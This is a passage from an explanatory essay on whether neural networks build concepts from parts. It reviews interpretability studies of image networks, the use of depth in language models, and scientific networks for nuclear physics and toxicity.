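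Bau and colleagues ran similar experiments on networks that generate pictures. In one trained on unlabeled pictures of churches and their surroundings, removing 20 tree units erased more than half of the tree pixels, and the network drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added a door where there had been a window, but not on a tree or in the sky. The effect of the door units therefore depends on the content around them, which is closer to composition than adding the same door anywhere would be.

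### Units described by logical formulas

A single label often describes a unit badly. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) looked for combinations of labels joined by AND, OR and NOT. Their program starts with the best single labels for a unit, extends each with one more label, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats. One unit in the last convolutional layer of a scene network had an IoU of 0.14 for "water", 0.15 for "water OR river", and 0.16 for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

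With up to ten concepts per formula, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was inevitable because a search that allows longer formulas still includes every shorter one. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, such as operating rooms, castles and bathrooms.

The word "compositional" here describes the formulas, not how the network computes. The search uses a unit's activations but not the weights that produce them. For one unit, it returned "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower". That unit may combine three earlier detectors, or it may respond to tall, narrow structures in a network that has no separate state for skyscrapers, lighthouses or water towers. Another unit matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas interpret as a detector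 for vertical rails, a concept missing from their list of labels. If they are right, the formula lists three objects where the unit detects one feature. The staircase lamp has the same problem, because "(first up OR second up) AND NOT (both up)" describes the output of both lamp networks, even though one of them has no unit for "both up".

The formulas are still useful for making predictions. Mu and Andreas used the weights between a unit and the possible answers to work out which answers it supports. They could then change the network's answer in predictable ways by pasting patches into photographs to activate or silence the unit. This supports the claim that the network uses these units, but it doesn't show what they are built from.

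### Reading the construction from the weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights that connect a unit to earlier units to find out what it is built from. They studied InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Their best-supported example is a family of units in an early layer that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding to a different orientation.

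These units receive much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights between two units form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each position in a small area. When two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights between them form a curve. At each point along it, a short piece of curve raises the later unit's activation if it points the right way and lowers it if it points the opposite way. The pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation.

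Olah and colleagues support this with several other kinds of evidence:

- The units respond to artificial curves in the expected orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When a photograph that activates one unit rotates, the unit gradually falls silent and the unit for the next orientation takes over.
- Units in the next layer use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes.

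In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the learned detectors. The two sets responded similarly to curves of many sizes and orientations. This is a demanding check, because a wrong account of the weights would probably not produce working detectors. The account may still be incomplete, since Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

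A car detector in a later layer is closer to the textbook example. It receives input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and responds when windows are near the top of its area and wheels near the bottom. A simplified version shows how a weighted sum can take account of arrangement. Give windows a weight of +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, do the reverse for wheels, and subtract 1 from the total:

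- An upright car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
- Wheels alone give 1 − 1 = 0.
- An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which the ReLU turns into 0.

This is composition of concepts by almost any standard, provided the earlier units really detect windows and wheels. The network also processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate paths that inhibit each other, then combines them in units that respond to either. But the evidence for these higher-level examples comes mostly from weights and pictures. Olah and colleagues had not yet tested their account of the dog heads by editing the weights. They also chose which circuits to present, so we can't infer from the examples what share of the network works this way.

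In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, a case of superposition. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Counting detectors unit by unit would miss a feature stored this way, even though the network had assembled a pure car detector one layer earlier.

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, so the detectors probably aren't an accident of one training run, although the researchers call this evidence anecdotal. They also found unexpected units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These units seem to help detect an object's edge against a blurred background.

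### Measuring one concept's share in another

Reading weights by hand is slow, and hard when units respond to several unrelated things. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built image networks in which they could calculate how much an early concept contributes to a later one. At chosen layers, they inserted a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The later layers received only this rewritten version, so the network's answer had to depend on these features, which they call concepts.

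They also replaced the usual layers with ones that have no added constants and can be written as

f(x) = M(x) x

where M(x) is a table of weights that depends on the input. Several such layers in a row still have this form, because for any particular image their tables multiply into one. Let uₖ be the activation of early concept k and mₖ its combined weight toward a later concept. The later concept's activation is then exactly

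m₁u₁ + m₂u₂ + m₃u₃ + …

with each term also summed over the positions in the image. The share of concept k is its term divided by a total. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues explain the network's final answers, this total is the sum of all positive terms, and they presumably use the same one between layers.

In their main example, a photograph of a school bus, an early "curve" concept contributes 2.9% to a later "wheel" concept. The dictionaries for the early layers of their convolutional networks have 8,192 concepts, so an equal division would give each about 0.01%. The curve contributes some 240 times as much, but this comparison exaggerates its importance because most concepts are inactive in any given image. If "wheel" were a simple combination of a few parts, as in the textbook illustration, we would expect a few large shares. A share of 2.9% suggests a sum of many small contributions,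 though a single example can't show whether this is typical.

A concept's share of the activation, though exact, differs from the effect of removing the concept, because removal would also change M(x). The basic unit in these networks multiplies a weighted sum by a measure of how closely the input's direction matches that of the weights. With weights (1, 0) and input (1, 1), the weighted sum is 1 and the match is about 0.71, so the output is about 0.71. The input's second component contributes zero because its weight is zero, but removing it raises both the match and the output to 1.

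Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested how concepts affect the network's final answer by deleting them in order of their calculated contribution. The answer's score fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by other measures of importance. Part of the early drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image, but their measure still did best when they left those in place. They don't report a similar test of one concept's effect on another, which the construction test requires.

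The layers didn't divide neatly into simple and complex concepts either. Early layers included "red dots" and "curves" but also "small animal legs", and late layers included "baby faces" but also "red surface". These specially designed networks came within three percentage points of the original networks' accuracy on ImageNet, so a network can work well while passing all its information at a given layer through such concepts. Ordinary networks may still organise their contents differently.

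### How much does the arrangement of parts matter?

A network that builds objects out of parts should be sensitive to how the parts are arranged. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tested how well a network can classify images without this sensitivity. Its BagNets compute evidence for each class from each patch of an image separately, then average it without regard to position. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the right class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of the photographs.

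Much of ImageNet therefore doesn't require anything like the car detector's rule about wheels and windows, so high accuracy on it is weak evidence that a network has learned how parts fit together. But BagNets are designed so that they can't use the arrangement of parts. Other networks can, and they may do so even when their answers are similar to those of BagNets.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 chose it about 22% of the time. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks mostly recognise textures.

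In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the experiment's design. The "texture" often included colours and bits of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on icons with silhouettes, which may have steered them toward shape.

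One study weakened shape, texture and colour separately, instead of making them conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape too. A filter smoothed away texture while mostly keeping the edges, and converting the images to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories.

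| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

*Accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.*

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, had the results closest to people's. The basic ResNet-50 can't be working like a BagNet with small patches, because it did badly once images were cut into shuffled pieces about 37 pixels wide. But people and all the networks kept most of their accuracy when the shuffled pieces were about 75 pixels wide. Both people and networks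 can apparently recognise these objects from a few large fragments, so the result is little evidence of whether either represents the whole as an arrangement of parts.

The comparison between shape and texture is less convincing than the one between networks and people. Burgert and colleagues found that their filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so a network that relied equally on both would lose more from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and modern training sometimes includes similar distortions. Networks trained on satellite photographs depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour, so convolutional networks probably don't all share one fixed bias.

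### Confident answers without recognisable parts

Networks can also be confident when no recognisable part is visible. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues repeatedly removed the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, networks remained confident with 95% of the image masked, when people could no longer make out anything meaningful in what was left. These networks must be able to reach an answer without detecting whole parts. This doesn't show that they do so when the whole photograph is available, because the method is designed to find whichever scattered pixels are sufficient.

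Adversarial examples show something similar with changes too small to notice. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit gives each number a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and someone changes every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the unit's weighted sum. Each change adds 0.0001, but together they add about 15. Real networks aren't single weighted sums, but many small changes can accumulate in them too.

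Adversarial examples can fool a network that composes concepts. If a small disturbance activates the wheel and window detectors, the car detector will respond too, because those detectors normally activate it. Bau and colleagues found that attacks on their scene network can be understood as attacks on the units that matter most for a class. In such cases the network misrepresents a part and passes the error to later layers. Adversarial examples therefore count mainly against correspondence, because they show that a "wheel detector" may respond to things that are nothing like wheels.

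### Which tests image networks pass

The results on the four tests differ by the kind of feature:

| Feature | Decodability | Use | Construction | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | Yes | Yes, from the weights | Yes, from the weights and a version built by hand | Good on artificial curves |
| Objects such as airplanes and snow | Yes | Yes, from removing units | Unknown for most, plausible for cars and dog heads | Fair on new photographs, poor under attack |
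| Scenes such as ski resorts | Yes | Not applicable, since they are the output | Partly, from removing object units | Moderate accuracy |

The composition claim holds for curves and very probably for some objects, but it hasn't been established for most of what these networks recognise. The small share of "curve" in "wheel" suggests that many intermediate steps may be more diffuse than the textbook picture. Duede's claim that there is *no* good reason to believe in composition is too strong for InceptionV1, where researchers can follow several steps through the weights.

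The car detector would be a good subject for a full construction test. A researcher could keep the photograph unchanged and move only the wheel detectors' activity from the bottom of the car detector's area to the top. If the network builds cars from parts as its weights suggest, the car detector should stop responding. Moving an unrelated detector's activity by the same distance should make little difference.

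## What language models do with their layers

Large language models have many more layers than the image networks in which researchers traced curve and car detectors. A model can use this depth to build concepts in many steps, but it doesn't have to. Experiments on open models suggest that they work out some intermediate facts and build on them. However, most of their layers, especially in the second half, seem to adjust an answer that is already partly formed.

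### A running total that every layer can change

The list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token (a word or piece of a word), and to which every layer adds its result, is the residual stream. If hₖ is the stream before layer k, aₖ is what the layer's attention heads add, and mₖ is what its feed-forward network adds, then

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + aₖ + mₖ

After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. A layer can therefore raise the score of an answer directly, and no later layer has to process what it added.

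A language model's layers can refine an answer or construct it from an intermediate result. Researchers can tell the two apart by skipping a layer and measuring how much the contributions of later layers change. For example, two hypothetical small models could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by giving "Austin" a score of 0.9. In the first model, each of three layers responds to "Dallas" and "capital" by adding 0.3 to the score. In the second, the first layer adds "Texas" to the stream, and a later layer uses it to add 0.9. If researchers skip the first layer of the first model, the other two layers still add 0.3 each, and the score falls to 0.6. If they skip the first layer of the second model, the later layer adds nothing because its contribution depends on "Texas" being in the stream.

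### Skipping layers in Llama

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. They ran a text through the model, ran it again without one of the layers, and calculated for every later layer

‖new contribution − original contribution‖ / ‖original contribution‖

where ‖…‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of its sum of squares. In the example above, the result is 0 for the model that refines and 1 for the model that constructs. They used ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, because earlier studies had found that removing layers harms mathematics more than other tasks. For each pair of layers, they reported the largest change at any position in any problem, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up.

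Skipping a layer in the first half often changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an early one did, but it had little effect on the layers after it, so the late layers work mostly independently of each other. The researchers also skipped layers only for the earlier part of a text and measured the effect on the rest. Skipping layers in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. This suggests that most of these layers don't compute intermediate results for use later in the text.

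The logit lens gives a similar picture. It converts the stream at a middle layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In Llama, the five most likely tokens begin to resemble the final five about halfway through the layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as "Guess-then-Refine". Early layers favour common tokens, which later layers replace with tokens that fit the context.

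Csordás and colleagues also found that the layers' contributions become much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network. This is weaker evidence, because the stream grows as layers add to it, so later contributions would be relatively small even in an untrained model. But gradual growth wouldn't explain such a sharp drop.

The results limit where composition can happen but don't rule it out. Late layers still use what the first half has added to the residual stream, and layers in the first half do affect each other. In a further test, the researchers removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, leaving everything else unchanged. A few layer pairs, some of them far apart, showed strong direct effects, so the model does build on earlier results across layers, even though its late layers mostly refine what is already there. The pattern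 resembled induction heads, a known mechanism in which one attention head uses the result of an earlier one to continue a repeated sequence.

Late layers also had a weak effect on later text in other Llama models and in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. The largest of the Qwen 3 models, Qwen 3 32B, differed in its early layers, which hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens. Then, at about layer 40, a single layer combined features from many of the preceding layers.

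### Do harder questions need more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, later steps should happen in later layers, and problems with more steps should use more of the model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score. If eₖ is the importance of layer k, measured by its effect on later tokens, the score is

d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + 3·e₃ + …) / (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …)

A four-layer model that relies equally on its first two layers scores 1.5, and one that relies equally on all four scores 2.5. The researchers used questions from MQuAKE, which require chaining together a known number of facts, and mathematics problems from MATH, which are rated by difficulty. With 20 examples for each number of facts and each difficulty level, the score didn't rise as the questions required more facts or the problems got harder.

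They also looked at individual problems. To find out how long the model needs information from a token, they replaced that token's state at one layer with an average state. In a basic arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the tokens, including those for later steps of the calculation, until about the middle of the model. The results for a question with two linked facts were less clear, but again the second half of the model seemed to contribute little.

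Csordás and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that these models don't break problems into parts, solve the parts and combine the results. The depth score averages over the whole model, so one extra lookup that takes two or three layers would barely change it, and with 20 examples per level a small change is easy to miss. Models can also take more steps by writing out their reasoning. They read each intermediate result back in as text, so a harder problem may lead to more written steps without a deeper computation for any one token. Csordás and colleagues describe written reasoning as a way around the lack of composition inside the model, and they acknowledge that they haven't explained how models solve complex problems without adapting their depth.

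Later studies mostly agree about ordinary language models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, a 2025 follow-up, found that larger models use more layers effectively, but about the same proportion of the total. Training Qwen 2.5 models to produce long written reasoning did not significantly increase the depth they used. Models also used about the same depth for commonsense questions as for competition mathematics.

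However, training can change this. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) examines older models, GPT-2 and Pythia, after further training on short stories about families. The task is to work out how two people are related, which takes more steps when more relatives link them. Models that were free to lose general language ability during this training used more layers on harder stories and reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easier ones. The signs of adapting were weaker in models that had to preserve that ability.

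Similarly, Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for deeper steps of a calculation. Further training an existing Llama model on the same kind of arithmetic had only a marginal effect. The result is tentative because they inspected only four arithmetic examples by hand for the small models, but it suggests that the cause is partly what language models learn to do, not only their design.

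### Larger models as stretched versions of smaller ones

A deeper model might use its extra layers for computations that a shallower model has too few layers to perform. To test this, Csordás and colleagues compared two independently trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's. If the large model performed new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small one.

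Layers in the small model best predicted layers at about the same relative depth in the large one. For example, a layer a third of the way through the small model best predicted one about a third of the way through the large model. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

This comparison involved only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 days of GPU time, and Csordás and colleagues say the result needs checking on other and deeper models. Also, a new and important computation could hardly affect the average prediction error if the large model performs it for only one question in a thousand. But the result makes it unlikely that most of the additional layers form a new level of abstraction on top of the old ones.

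Adding layers seems to help. Across 132 open models, depth predicted benchmark performance even after controlling for layer width. Refinement can explain some of this, since many small corrections can produce a better answer than a few large ones. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model could benefit from depth, including "compositional assembly", the textbook picture, and gradual refinement along a smooth path. Based on how the stream changes from layer to layer, the paper finds that most layers in language models don't do compositional assembly. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds that the important work is similarly concentrated in a subset of layers in models trained on proteins.

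### Intermediate facts that researchers can swap

The best evidence for construction comes from questions like the one about Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied such questions with attribution graphs, which show how features contributed to later features and to the answer for a particular prompt. For the Dallas question, the graph included features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

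This comes close to passing the construction test. The graph traces where "Texas" comes from, and the swap shows that later layers use it to find the capital. If the model had only memorised "Dallas, capital, Austin", we would not expect the swap to make it answer "Sacramento". However, each graph covers a single prompt and describes a simplified stand-in for the model, so it is important that the swap was done in the model itself.

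*CaKE* (2025) reports a similar intervention on many questions. According to the paper, the model first works out the intermediate entity (Texas, in the example) at the end of the phrase that describes it. The model then moves this information to the last token and combines it there with the second relation ("capital of"). Replacing the entity at the last token succeeded in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen 2.5 7B, while replacing the relation succeeded only about 55% of the time in both models. The models therefore seem to store the entity in a form that is easy to replace, while the relation is harder to isolate.

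*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) edited an earlier step in the reasoning of models that process both images and text. In 40 test cases, the models saw a national flag and answered questions such as which administrative division contains the country's capital. Editing only the representation of the country could redirect the final answer, and editing the representation of the capital as well gave better control. The first result is expected if the model works out the capital from the country. The second suggests that editing the country doesn't always change the model's representation of the capital, or that some information about the original capital reaches the answer by another route.

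Training doesn't always produce this ability. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models can learn to chain facts without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) identifies one obstacle. Suppose a model has learned "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin". Texas is an output in the first fact and an input in the second, and nothing in the training requires the model to represent the two in the same way. If it doesn't, it can't use the result of the first step in the second. In the experiments, small transformers failed on combinations they hadn't seen. Adding trivial examples in which the model only had to repeat the entity, as in "Texas, Texas", restored the link between the two representations.

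A network can therefore hold all the right parts and still be unable to compose them, which also helps explain why extra layers may go unused. An intermediate result helps only if a later layer can both read it and access the next fact. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a fact that an early layer can look up may not be available to a later one. Csordás and colleagues tested this idea with MoEUT, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. On arithmetic, MoEUT used more of its depth than an ordinary transformer. When both models were trained to predict only the answers, MoEUT solved 63% of a set of longer multiplications and divisions, compared with 48% for the ordinary transformer. When both were also trained to predict the questions, MoEUT did slightly worse, solving 36% compared with 41%.

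### Why both findings can be right

A swap shows that some intermediate content matters for an answer, while the layer-skipping experiments measure how work is spread across all the model's layers. Chaining two facts might take ten layers out of 80, mostly in the first half, and the other 70 could be doing something else. Researchers will therefore find construction in a model if they look only for circuits, but mostly refinement if they average over its layers.

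Csordás and colleagues accept that the circuits Lindsey and colleagues describe combine low-level operations into higher-level ones, but they have not seen a mechanism that sometimes produces an answer directly and at other times passes its result to another high-level mechanism. In the Dallas example, the same part of the model would answer "Which state is Dallas in?" and also supply the state when the question is about the capital. A researcher could test for such reuse fairly easily by finding the components that produce "Texas" for the direct question, disabling them, and checking whether the model also fails the question about the capital but still answers most questions about other facts correctly.

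The combination claim isn't in doubt here. The composition claim holds for some facts and some questions, but it probably doesn't describe what a typical layer in a language model does.

### Atoms smaller than human concepts

If models do build contents from parts, it isn't obvious that the parts match the ones people would choose. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared the two directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three language models and called the resulting features "atoms". They wanted each state to break down into atoms in only one way. If a state uses at most K atoms, and the overlap between any two atoms is below

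1 / (2K − 1)

then no other combination of K or fewer atoms gives the same state. For three atoms, the overlap has to stay below 0.2. Hu and colleagues call a dictionary "stable" to the extent that it meets this condition. The word refers to telling atoms apart, and says nothing about whether a second training run would find the same ones.

For the human side, they used HowNet, a database in which experts describe the meanings of words with semantic primitives called sememes. Each sememe comes with a list of the words it applies to, and each atom has a list of the words that activate it. Hu and colleagues compared the lists with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the atom's words that belong to the sememe) and recall (the share of the sememe's words that activate the atom):

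F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a sememe covers ten animals. An atom that responds only to three of them has perfect precision but a recall of 0.3, so its F1 is 0.46. Adding a second atom that responds only to four of the other seven raises the F1 to 0.82.

Only about 1% of the 2,135 sememes (HowNet's semantic primitives) corresponded to a single atom. Most needed more than six, usually from several layers, and sememes that cover more words tended to need more atoms. Sememes are therefore not the primitives of these models, whose atoms are mostly narrower. This fits Duede's doubt that parts of a network can be matched to familiar concepts, though it doesn't show that the models have no parts.

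Hu and colleagues describe the combinations as compositions, but their search program did the combining, repeatedly adding whichever atom improved the score most. An atom for dogs in layer 5 and an atom for horses in layer 20 can together cover part of "animal" even if no layer combines them. A union of lists is also a weak form of composition, because it specifies which things count as animals but not what they have in common.

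Chance may account for some of the match, because the search had so many atoms to draw on. For the smallest model, the dictionaries held up to 3.8 million in total. Hu and colleagues showed that combinations spread over more layers didn't score higher, which rules out one source of inflated scores, but all the combinations came from the same pool. Repeating the search with the atoms' word lists shuffled, or with atoms from an untrained model, would better show how much a search can find by luck.

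### A hierarchy within a single layer

Models can also organise concepts into a hierarchy without using several layers. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for groups of units that tend to be active together inside one feed-forward network. They collected the units' activations for many tokens in a table A and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables,

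A ≈ ZY

where each column of Z describes a group of units and Y says how strongly each group is active for each token. They then applied the same procedure to the groups themselves, allowing fewer groups each time, which forces similar ones to merge. In GPT-2, groups for individual days merged into groups for the weekend or the middle of the week, and finally into a general "day of the week".

The groups overlap in a revealing way. All seven days share a core of units, and each day also has some units of its own. To see what these units do, Shafran and colleagues gave a larger version of GPT-2 the words "I think that", amplified one set of units at a time, and measured how the scores of the days changed as possible next tokens:

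| Units amplified | Monday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all seven days | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.4 | +4.7 |
| Specific to Thursday | −0.9 | +4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Specific to Sunday | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.8 | +2.6 |

The shared units raise the output for every day, while the specific units raise it for their own day and mostly lower it for the others. "Sunday" therefore seems to consist of a general part and a more specific one, and both affect the output as their labels predict. This is composition in a reasonable sense, and the evidence for it comes from interventions.

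The researchers built the tree of concepts, from Sunday up to "day of the week", by repeated merging. Its levels don't correspond to a sequence of steps in the model, because units in the same feed-forward layer work in parallel and none receives another's output. A hierarchy of concepts inside a model is therefore no evidence that the model built the hierarchy layer by layer.

The result also affects how we should interpret the features that sparse autoencoders find. A larger dictionary often splits a feature from a smaller one into several narrower features, much as "day of the week" splits into seven days. Shafran and colleagues think this splitting may reflect how the model itself combines units, and not just be a side effect of the method. Leask and colleagues drew a more sceptical conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also from 2025. They found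 that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss, and that a second autoencoder can break many features down further. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features such as "scientist" and "Germany".

If so, the dictionary size partly determines what counts as a simple part. "Einstein" can be a single feature in one dictionary and a combination of features in another. This undermines attempts to use a single autoencoder to count a model's concepts or to show that one of them is primitive. It doesn't affect the swaps of Texas and California, which only require that the features carry the right content and that later layers respond to it.

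### Do features combine or just add up?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how features interact after they enter the stream. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed different subsets of them, and recorded how the model's output changed. They then asked how much of the variation remained unexplained if every feature had a fixed effect of its own. For two features, with all four subsets equally likely, the unexplained share is

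(interaction)² / (16 × variance of the output)

If the effects add up, the share is 0. If the output is 1 only when both features are present, the interaction is 1, the variance is 3/16, and the share is one third. For the staircase lamp, the interaction is −2 and the variance is 1/4. The share is 1 because the separate effects explain none of the variance.

Across three language models and six simple behaviours, such as copying a word or making a verb agree with its subject, the unexplained share was often small. In all three models, it was higher for recalling facts than for copying or agreement. It was lower in late layers than in early ones in eight of nine comparisons. One could read this drop as a sign that later layers contain cleaner, more independent concepts.

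Ma and colleagues had a control that shows why this would be a mistake. They replaced the 16 features with 16 random mixtures that had the same total and spanned the same directions. The unexplained share fell with depth for these meaningless mixtures too, again in eight of nine comparisons. At least part of the trend must therefore come from the rest of the model. After a late layer, there are fewer layers left in which anything could interact. (The same problem affected the network for bike rentals.)

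However, the learned features had a smaller unexplained share than the random mixtures in all 33 comparisons, at every layer tested. For subject–verb agreement in one model, the typical share was 0.02 for the learned features and 0.12 for the random mixtures. The autoencoders had found directions whose effects are unusually easy to predict one by one.

Ma and colleagues call this property compositionality, but it differs from the composition of concepts and may even be evidence against it. If a later layer combined two features into new content that required both, their joint effect would differ from the sum of their separate effects, and the unexplained share would rise. We would expect small shares if later layers mostly add up evidence for an answer already in the stream. But none of the six behaviours involved chaining two facts. Repeating the measurement on questions like the one about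 Dallas, just before the model looks up the capital, would show whether interactions become stronger where a model has something to construct.

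## Scientific networks checked against what is known

To check whether a network's knowledge of a domain is correct, researchers need a domain that people already understand well. In nuclear physics, toxicology, gene regulation and chess, researchers have found that networks learned things that agree with established knowledge. The most convincing results come from studies that derived a prediction from the network and then tested it in the laboratory or on people. But none of these studies shows that a network composed its knowledge layer by layer.

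### A nuclear network and a physics formula

An atomic nucleus consists of Z protons and N neutrons, and its binding energy is the energy needed to pull them all apart. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained small networks to predict this energy and other properties for 3,363 nuclei. The networks received Z and N as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 follows 50 or that 50 is even. As with ElemNet's elements, any such pattern had to come from the values the network learned to predict. (These sometimes included Z and N themselves, but the numbers fell into order without them too.)

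Physicists have an approximate formula for binding energy. With A = N + Z, it is

E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ

The first four terms describe the nucleus's volume, its surface, the repulsion between protons, and the binding energy lost when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. The pairing term δ is positive when N and Z are both even, negative when both are odd, and zero otherwise. A later theory, the shell model, adds a correction for "magic numbers" such as 20, 28, 50 and 82, which make a nucleus unusually stable.

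Kitouni and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the last hidden layer and compared each component with each physical term. If x lists a component's values for all nuclei and y lists a term's values, their similarity is

x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

One component resembled the volume term, another the pairing term, and a third the shell correction, including its steps at the magic numbers.

The match with the volume term means little. If A is spread evenly from zero upwards, the volume and surface terms have a similarity of 0.99, so a component that matches one will match the other almost as well. The patterns for pairing and magic numbers are much more specific. But Kitouni and colleagues selected striking matches from many components and about ten terms, and they didn't report how well an untrained network's components would match.

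Their comparison of networks that generalised with networks that memorised is more informative. They trained networks on between 10% and 90% of the data, from three random starts at each percentage. All the networks fitted their training data very well, but those that had arranged the proton and neutron numbers in order, and separated even numbers from odd ones, were better at predicting nuclei outside their training data. So these patterns seem to be part of what carries over to new cases.

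Kitouni and colleagues also altered the network's internal values. Its first step turns each proton or neutron number into a list of values, and these lists lay along a helix. Stretching the helix shifted all the predictions, much as a larger volume term would. Widening it made the energy fall more steeply on either side of the most stable combinations, much as a larger fourth term would. The network therefore uses the helix to make its predictions. A helix isn't required, though, because a network trained without weight decay placed the numbers along a curve of a different shape and reached somewhat comparable accuracy.

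None of this shows composition across layers. The pairing term requires little combining, because a network can assign +½ to each even proton or neutron number and −½ to each odd one, then add the two values. The sum is 1 when both numbers are even, −1 when both are odd, and 0 otherwise. The fourth term requires an interaction between N and Z, since (N − Z)² contains −2NZ. Kitouni and colleagues point out that the split between even and odd numbers at the start resembles the pairing component at the end. To test whether the network builds the pairing component from that split, they could have shifted a proton number's representation along the direction that separates even from odd, then checked whether the pairing component changed while the others stayed the same.

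A network can also learn something useful that doesn't resemble textbook knowledge. Kitouni and colleagues searched for a compact formula that describes two of the components, and used it to predict binding energy. Its typical error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the physicists' formula on the same data. But their formula contains the sine of a weighted difference between N and Z, which has no obvious physical meaning.

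### Toxic parts of molecules

A toxicophore is a part of a molecule that makes it toxic. In *Interpretable Deep Learning in Drug Discovery*, Preuer, Klambauer and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on about 12,000 molecules and twelve toxic effects, looking for units that detect toxicophores. The input listed only the fragments of up to five atoms in each molecule, so the network had to assemble any larger structure from these fragments. On average over the twelve effects, the network ranked a toxic molecule above a harmless one 77% of the time.

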